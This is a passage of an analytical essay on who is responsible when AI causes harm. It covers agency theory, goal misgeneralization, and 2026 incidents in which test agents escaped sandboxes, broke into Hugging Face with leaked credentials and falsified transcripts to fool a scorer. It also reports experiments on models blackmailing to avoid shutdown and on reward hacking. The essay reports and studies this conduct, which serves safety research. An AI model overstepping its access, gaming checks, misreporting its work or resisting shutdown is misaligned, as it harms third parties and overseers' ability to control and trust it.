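The story's description of the machine also affected the ratings. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. Adding a developer who skipped the security tests also lowered the user's rating and left the AI's largely unchanged. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so participants could raise one party's rating without lowering another's. Participants were responding to short stories rather than deciding court cases, but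 their ratings suggest that a company could alter how much its customers seem to have caused just by describing its product in more detail.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have long treated risk as depending on causes that interact. These are a hazard, such as an earthquake, exposure, meaning the people and property in its path, and vulnerability, meaning how easily those people and property are harmed. An earthquake under an empty desert is not a disaster. The same earthquake might kill thousands in a city of badly built flats and very few in a city that enforces its building code. For this reason, scholars have argued since the 1970s that disasters are not simply natural.

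A common shorthand is to multiply the three factors together. If any of them is zero, there is no harm, so all of the harm comes from their interaction. To reduce it, people need to know which factor they can change, not what percentage of the deaths the earthquake caused. They cannot stop earthquakes, so they strengthen buildings.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied this scheme to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. They argued that researchers had concentrated on hazards and should study just as closely what leaves societies exposed and vulnerable. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, credit them with showing that more paths lead to such a catastrophe than researchers had considered. Some of these paths require only narrow AI, or systems built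 for limited tasks.

The comparison favours the amplifier view because it emphasises the condition of the society that the hazard strikes. It fits AI less well in two respects. People build AI systems, so they could reduce the hazard itself by building safer ones or none. And an earthquake shakes strong and weak buildings alike, whereas a system that pursued goals of its own might search for the weakest point in a society's defences. Hazard and vulnerability would then no longer be separate factors, and strengthening one defence might only lead the system to target another.

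### A jury's answer

Courts sometimes have to assign percentages of fault anyway. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

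In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that the driver, McGee, was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jurors could not have derived these figures from the but-for test. An attentive driver would have prevented the crash, and so would a car that stopped by itself, so both failures were necessary for it. The jurors were instead judging how badly each party behaved. They assigned no share to the machine because they were dividing responsibility between a man and a company.

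The two causes were not independent either. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury found the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. In the jury's view, Tesla had therefore made some of McGee's errors more likely, and a different jury could reasonably have assigned part of his 67% of the fault to Tesla.

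Tesla's share of the damages was larger than its share of the responsibility. The award against it included compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what it owed after the verdict.

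Tesla asked the judge to throw out the award, reduce it or order a new trial. It argued that no carmaker should have to insure the world against reckless drivers, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report named after the case. Tesla was engaging in causal selection by treating the reckless driver as the cause and the car as background. Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's request in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Insurance Journal (2026) expected Tesla to appeal.

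By July the case was before a federal appeals court. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in support of overturning the verdict. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Failing that, they wanted the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, a cap they said Florida law requires. That would cut the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million but leave the jury's 67/33 split of responsibility unchanged.

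## When is an AI system an agent rather than an instrument?

The jury in the Tesla case could treat the car as an instrument of the people who made and used it, without deciding whether the car had goals of its own. The independent-cause view, at least as Bensinger and colleagues defend it, requires some AI systems to be agents, because a system must have goals to pursue the wrong ones.

### Three criteria of agency

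The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency through the ways we predict what things will do. *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017) summarises his three stances. In the physical stance, we apply laws such as gravity. In the design stance, we expect a thing to do what people made it to do. In the intentional stance, we work out what a rational agent in its position would believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

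We can predict what a thermostat will do by knowing that a switch closes when the room gets cold. Saying that it wants the room at 20°C and believes it is at 18°C doesn't improve the prediction. Goals are more useful for predicting a recommendation algorithm. Few people could trace why it picked a particular video, but anyone could guess that the next one will also tend to keep the user watching. A 2026 AI agent may take hundreds of steps to repair a program, and knowing its goal is often the only practical way to predict what it will do. On this approach, agency comes in degrees and depends partly on how much the observer knows.

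In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) set three conditions for agency. An agent must be interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside trigger) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it responds). An ordinary thermostat is only interactive. A recommendation algorithm that refreshes its rankings overnight and learns from clicks meets all three conditions, as does an AI agent that keeps working while its user is away and drops a failing plan. But whether a system counts as an agent depends on which of its features we choose to observe. To a user, the recommendation rules seem to change every week, while an engineer who reads the code may see one fixed rule for learning from clicks.

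*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, which researchers can test by experiment. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it chooses left. If the cheese is instead usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, its best choice becomes left. The same happens if the cheese stays where it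 was but the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that switches in both cases is choosing for the sake of the cheese. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done equally well at the start, but it would never switch.

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly concluded that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that uses trial, error and reward, the training process is an agent. The finished system generally isn't, because it no longer learns. The weights of today's AI agents also usually stay fixed while they work, but these agents read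 the result of each step and revise their plans. If a user warns one that two commands have swapped functions, it will normally swap how it uses them, so it seems to be an agent for as long as the task lasts.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Recommendation algorithm | 2026 AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: do goals help us predict it? | Hardly | Often | Yes, and little else does |
| Floridi and Sanders: is it interactive, autonomous and adaptable? | Interactive only | All three, if it keeps learning | All three, during a task |
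| Kenton and colleagues: would it change if its actions had different effects? | Only if we include its designers | Yes, if we include its training | Yes, during a task |

Recommendation algorithms also show how a system might acquire an aim that nobody intended. Some researchers worried that these algorithms would push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable and so easier to get clicks from. One proposed solution was to reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how recommended content changes people's minds. The algorithm could therefore still adapt to how easily users are influenced. It would then be influencing their opinions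 in a goal-directed way, even though its developers had tried to prevent this.

### Can researchers tell what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three fit its behavior. If the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, so we cannot distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a researcher's model fits the system.

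An experiment with a language model raised a similar difficulty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, move through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key. It is hard to tell from this behaviour alone whether the model had a second goal or was just distracted.

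The researchers therefore also examined the model's internal activity and recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, which included the model's own position and the goal. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. Some apparent mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. An observer who saw only the moves could wrongly conclude that the model had a different goal.

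Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is a good reason to distrust precise statements about what an AI system wants. It is a weaker reason to doubt that some systems have goals at all, because people's goals are ambiguous in the same ways and we still use them to predict one another's behavior fairly well.

### Agents and moral agents

An agent in this sense needs neither consciousness nor moral responsibility. A mouse that takes cheese is an agent but isn't morally responsible, and a company that sets its prices to maximise profit meets Kenton and colleagues' criterion without being conscious. Floridi and Sanders would call some systems moral agents because their actions can be good or evil, even if those systems have no free will, mental states or responsibility. Their *Artificial Evil* discusses harm from autonomous software as a hybrid of moral evil, such as war, and natural evil, such as earthquakes.

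Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She used a traditional account in which an action has to meet five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the mental states cause that behavior; the behavior has an effect; and the effect helps or harms someone. She thought computers can meet the last four conditions but not the first, because an intention to act comes from freedom. Some computer systems are unpredictable, but she held that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom. She still counted computers as moral entities because people design them to behave in particular ways, and those designs make some human actions possible and others easier.

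Suppose soldiers lay a landmine and, many years later, a child steps on it. Nobody intended to kill that child, but the purposes of the designers and soldiers explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson applied the same reasoning to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and improves its methods as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it is doing. But she argued that it "learns as it was programmed to learn" and that they take a risk by releasing it.

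Her argument is more convincing about blame than about causes. If the program learned to attack hospitals, which its user had hoped to spare, the user would still be to blame for the risk, but the user's purposes would not explain the attacks.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has practical reasons for treating AI as a tool. By the title *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) meant that robots should be servants people own and that nobody should mistake them for persons. She argued that if a robot does damage, its operator or manufacturer should answer for it, as with any other tool. She worried that organisations would use machines to lower the standard they owe the public. An unstaffed railway station may sell tickets well, but if the early train fails to stop on a Sunday, nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport. In *Piercing the AI veil*, Bryson (2025)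 complained that people discuss "responsibility gaps" as if AI were a newly discovered species, when there are right and wrong ways to design and use it.

Bryson accepts the word "agent" in a broad sense. She called a digital assistant "an agent, an actor" in 2010, and in *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026) she applies the word to anything that brings about change, including chemicals. She reserves moral agency for those a society holds responsible.

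The *Principles of Robotics*, British guidelines that Bryson helped write, describe robots as "just tools". Prescott objected that this is true of most current robots but need not be true of all robots. People convinced that AI is only a tool might also miss the early signs of a dangerously capable system. Bryson could answer that we already watch dangerous tools closely, such as nuclear reactors. But we need to know what to watch for, and someone who expects only malfunctions and misuse may not look for a system competently pursuing the wrong goal.

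### How training can produce goals nobody chose

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson wrote that we determine robots' goals, either directly or by specifying how they acquire their intelligence. But we can choose how a system learns without choosing what it learns to pursue.

Developers reward behaviour because they can observe and score it. The training algorithm then strengthens whatever in the model produced the rewarded behaviour. Often several internal goals could have produced that behaviour, and rewards cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. Which goal the model acquires may depend on which is easiest to learn. Nobody will notice the difference until the model is in a situation where the goals require different actions.

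An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when it is rewarded for the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and dodges enemies to reach a coin. Researchers rewarded a system for reaching the coin, but trained it on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Getting the coin and getting to the end of the level therefore earned the same reward on every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system generally ignored it and ran on to the end. It could still play the game, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of skill.

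*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and also trained the system with coins placed at random in the last fifth of each level. That version learned to collect coins anywhere. Varied training can therefore prevent the failure if developers know what to vary. They can easily tell in a game with one coin, but an agent that works across a whole company's computers may have learned from thousands of regularities, and its developers would have to guess which will not last.

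A sceptic could say that the system had learned a habit of running right rather than a goal. Putting the end of the level on the left would test this. If the system turned round, reaching the end would look like its goal, and if it kept running right, "habit" would be the better word. A bad habit is usually easier to contain than a bad goal, because a system acting out of habit won't look for a way round an obstacle.

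### Pachocki's forecast

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes the most advanced AI as "grown more than designed", because it comes from repeating a simple adjustment many times on an enormous amount of computing power, and nobody fully understands the result. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. As systems become more capable, people give them work that is less and less like their training, and good behaviour may not carry over. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents avoided manipulating people but overstepped in other ways. Further training can also undo earlier progress, because a model with apparently good principles may learn to bend its reasoning to suit very hard objectives when it is under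 enough pressure to achieve them.

Pachocki predicts that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives", and that they will get people to work with them by bargaining, trickery or blackmail. He also expects the boundary between misuse and misalignment to blur. Suppose a criminal trains an agent to break into banks. Having learned to act maliciously, the agent might go on to attack targets the criminal never had in mind.

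As OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki knows its unreleased systems well. Parts of his essay also conflict with OpenAI's commercial interests, since he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But he argues that the world will need powerful, aligned AI for defence, which OpenAI intends to supply. His statement about agents' own objectives is a prediction, and the essay contains no experiment showing that a current system has lasting goals of its own.

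### Does the word "agent" mislead?

Critics say that statements like Pachocki's are anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that lack them. People do this readily. Prescott describes a 1944 experiment in which viewers watched an animation of simple moving shapes and described the shapes as living beings, mostly people. In her 2026 talk, Bryson argued that companies exploit this tendency, and that AI is a corporate product that people often use to blur accountability.

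The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. Engineers usually mean that a system can run without step-by-step supervision, while philosophers who follow Kant mean that a rational being can set its own moral law. According to AIhub, no current AI system is autonomous in the second sense, and blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. In Undark (2026), a bioethicist warned that legal personhood for AI agents would invite "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by blaming the agent. This worry is realistic, since participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment rated the user as less of a cause when the AI was merely described as two components.

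Talk of goals can be accurate even though, as the critics rightly say, calling something an agent excuses nobody. If we say that the CoinRun system was heading for the end of the level, we correctly predict that it will still go there when the coin moves. If we take the design stance and describe the system only by what its developers built it to do, we wrongly predict that it will fetch the coin. The design stance fails in the same way whenever a system is misaligned, so engineers who refused to talk about goals would have trouble describing the failure that the independent-cause view is about.

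### Three questions to ask about an incident

Investigators can avoid much of this dispute by asking, for each harmful act, whether anyone told the system to do it, whether anyone wanted the result, and whether the system adapted its behaviour to reach that result.

| Instructed? | Wanted? | Adapted? | Likely description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Misuse of an instrument | A fraudster has a chatbot write a fake invoice |
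| Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse of an agent | A criminal releases Johnson's program, which learns better ways to infect computers |
| No | Yes | Yes | Human and machine causes together | A manager sets an agent a sales target, suspects that it is lying to customers and looks away |
| No | No | No | Mistake | An agent overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair |
| No | No | Yes | Misalignment | A programmer asks an agent to fix some software, and it tries one trick after another to hide the faults |

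The answers don't determine who is to blame, since the programmer in the last row may have been careless. Each act should also be considered separately. If a criminal sends an agent to rob a bank and it goes on to attack a hospital, the robbery is misuse and the attack may be misalignment.

Investigators should write down what "the result" means before they answer whether anyone wanted it. In Carro and Lagnado's story of the AI that chose to hack bank accounts, the user wanted the money but, as far as we know, not the theft. Somebody therefore wanted the result if it means "more money", but perhaps nobody did if it means "stolen money". "Stolen money" is the better description because the question is about the harm.

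The third question is the hardest to answer from records alone. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's main way of checking what its models are doing, reading their written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Investigators can also rerun the task in a copy of the original environment with the system's original route blocked. If the system stops or reports the problem, the harm was more likely a mistake. If it repeatedly finds other routes to the same result, it is adapting. Good behavior in the rerun is weaker evidence than bad behavior because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with the wrong goals might behave well when doing so served those goals.

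## Have AI systems done harm that nobody intended?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told them to. Two detailed accounts appeared in late August, one of them OpenAI's own technical report. For the other, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

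### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum ability, so it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests. It relied instead on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that should have cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

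Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the named flaw did not lead to the flag. ExploitGym estimates that this problem affects 30 to 40% of the target programs. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model.

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. The next day, an agent that had decided its task was impossible found a way to leave a note where other agents would see it, asking for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. About 1,200 used this improvised message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the rest.

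By then agents had got past their isolation and reached the internet. On 10 July one found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for other parts of the company's systems, along with a limited amount of internal data. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

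Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems set off an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

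### What were the agents after?

According to OpenAI, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly looking for information about the program that would score their work.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they concluded that a second check would examine their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had never installed such a check, but much of what followed, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to defeat it.

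The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned the scorer, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The motives overlap, but the scorer is more worrying because an agent that learns to fool it could pass any task it grades, not just those with stolen solutions.

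The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One agent that recognised this still went on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to data after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Many agents also worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and at least 96 succeeded on a small scale. Their stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and rarely to fool people.

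These conclusions depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain their behaviour. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they marked any removal that affected their conclusions.

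### Two readings of the incident

This is the kind of harm to expect if the independent-cause view is right. Nobody instructed or wanted the attack, and the agents looked for another route whenever one failed, so by the test for agency it was misalignment rather than a mistake. Hundreds of agents organised themselves without a human leader. OpenAI also had a responsible purpose, since it was running the test partly to decide what safeguards its models needed.

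But the agents' goal was fairly familiar. OpenAI trains its models to earn high scores, and the agents were trying to get one. Training had also accidentally rewarded cheating. OpenAI later found that one agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, had broken into the place that held the original, copied it and earned the reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The investigators reported no lasting aim such as survival or power. Agents that would wreck their own runs to help the group are poor evidence for a drive towards self-preservation, which about half of Field's experts expect of sufficiently advanced systems.

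The independent-cause view is also hard to reconcile with how much the agents' circumstances mattered. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board. After the incident, OpenAI ran a model on ExploitGym with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. In preliminary experiments, the model broke into other systems less than 1% as often as it had before. The difference should have been much smaller if the danger lay in the model alone.

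The amplifier view starts from those surroundings. OpenAI chose a test with impossible tasks, removed the filters, gave some agents enough computing time to run for days, and started tens of thousands of them at once. It also had warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training left notes asking one another for files | The report mentions none at the time |
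| 26 May | Agents used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff replaced the service, fixed the known flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |

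OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Resuming the tests on 7 July looks like a failure even by the narrow definition, because staff had just found agents in control of an internal system. The leaders responsible for incident response had not realised how important the message board was. Switching off the filters is easier to defend, because a laboratory cannot measure a dangerous ability while blocking it.

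The amplifier view cannot easily explain the attack itself. Toyama's technologies multiplied something that people already wanted, and nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face even on a small scale. Most software returns an error when it cannot complete a task, but these agents attacked another company. Negligence explains why nobody stopped them, but not why they attacked.

The incident therefore would not have happened without both the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's failures, much as most of the harm in the invented benefits office depended on both the AI system and the failing institution. It would be more informative to know how much harm remains after people fix their own and their institutions' failures, and OpenAI soon had some evidence about that.

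### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring after July, but on 20 September another agent got out. *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a full account. An internal research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues about the person. When the search tool OpenAI had provided failed, the model tried to reach ordinary search engines, which the sandbox blocked. It then probed the sandbox until it found a gap that let it query a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, and after the chatbot answered "Paris", it asked about the blog post.

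OpenAI's monitoring system raised its highest alarm about 12 minutes after the first reply, and a person was looking at the case three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but the mechanism failed, and staff were confused about whether they had stopped it. Somebody finally shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. Staff later discovered that a system for detecting this kind of network activity had left out the environment the agent was working in.

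On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause lasted until 1 October, and ChatGPT stayed available. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's second such pause in three months, and that the company considered the escape less serious than July's.

In its August report, OpenAI had attributed the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The September task had nothing to do with hacking, and the reports mention no message board. In both cases, an agent could not finish its task by permitted means and kept looking for other ways. According to 北京商报, the training process already penalised escapes of this kind. The July attack now looks more like one result of a tendency that these models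 share than a freak accident.

The repairs did help. The alarm that led OpenAI to the cause came 11 days after the first escape in July, but only about 15 minutes after the one in September. The September agent asked a chatbot questions, whereas the July agents had broken into a company. In terms of the model described earlier, F fell and so did the harm, but not to zero. Two incidents involving different tasks cannot show where the harm would level off. Human failure still caused part of the remaining harm, since the shutdown mechanism did not work and the monitoring had a gap. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, likewise reports that the upgrades after July were insufficient. Before the second escape, researchers had told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable (*AI's agent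 containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and disclosed three in which models had reached real computers outside the test, according to 北京商报. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. A configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, so human error is a larger part of the explanation in these cases. Some of the models may have mistaken the real computers for part of the exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published earlier in 2026, recorded dozens of other cases in which agents clearly violated the intentions of developers or users. Those cases came from all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

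### What experiments found

Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. They can't do this with the events of July 2026 to test whether more care by OpenAI would have changed what happened.

The best-known early experiments are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Blackmail almost disappeared when the scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its assigned goal. Instructing the models not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of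 no such behaviour in real use.

Later experiments have mostly studied a more ordinary behavior called reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating on it. On the day that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five models it had tested on hacking tasks sometimes cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the testers asked. The institute cautioned that this does not prove the models intended to deceive.

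*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested whether telling models not to cheat stops them. It gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no warning, and in 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test's own computers. Clear instructions evidently matter a great deal, which supports the amplifier view, but a user who gives them can still get an agent that ignores them.

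Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads between agents, in 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Before any teammate had submitted anything, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. Seeing a cheat rejected did little to deter agents, as 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer turned one down. The habit also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

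These results make the speed of the July attack less surprising. They also show the reverse of the usual amplifier view, in which AI amplifies human failures. Here the fault first appears in the AI agents, and a human decision about whether they can see one another's work multiplies it.

### Why do some models cheat so much more than others?

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test uses 25 scenarios and 20 models to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI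 та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

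The highest rate in this table is nearly 80 times the lowest. Capability alone doesn't explain the gap, because some of the strongest models have the lowest rates. Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Differences in what developers do from one model to the next must account for much of the gap. They might remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise it when they catch it, or train the model further on following the user's intentions. According to 茄子, the AI Security Institute similarly concluded from its own tests that cheating depended heavily on training techniques and not only on capability.

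This partly supports the amplifier view. Once one company has shown that a rate near 1% is achievable, a rival that releases a model with a rate above 60% looks negligent, at least if it knows how to do better. Some of the harm then moves from A to F. But developers' influence over the rate does not mean that the cheating begins with them. If the best rate held across 10,000 runs, about 80 would still involve cheating. That would be troublesome, since the message board in July began with a single agent.

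The low rates may also make the strongest models look safer than they are. An agent that can do the work honestly has less reason to cheat, and Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, whereas the trouble in July was concentrated among tasks that no model could solve. OpenAI has the best scores in the table even though its agents escaped twice in 2026. These facts are consistent because the escapes mostly involved unreleased research models running without the safeguards of its products. The tracker is useful to customers choosing a model, but it is much less informative about models that companies don't release.

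Cheating on small tasks may still be a warning about larger ones. InternetUA describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Are the tests too contrived?

Many researchers doubted the early experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of the wrong goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Ape researchers had reported striking anecdotes of chimpanzees using signs. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues thought that AI researchers were making similar mistakes by relying on anecdotes, often without proper controls, and describing models in terms of human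 desires without a clear theory of what those terms meant.

The blackmail scenario shows why the objection is plausible. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, and in a story where a machine facing shutdown discovers its enemy's secret, blackmail is an obvious next step. Anthropic acknowledged that it had left the models few other options and had put the important facts unusually close together. Its results include some evidence against role-play. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. We'd expect the opposite if the model misbehaved only when it treated the scenario as fiction. But Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote, which may not reliably show whether it had recognized the test.

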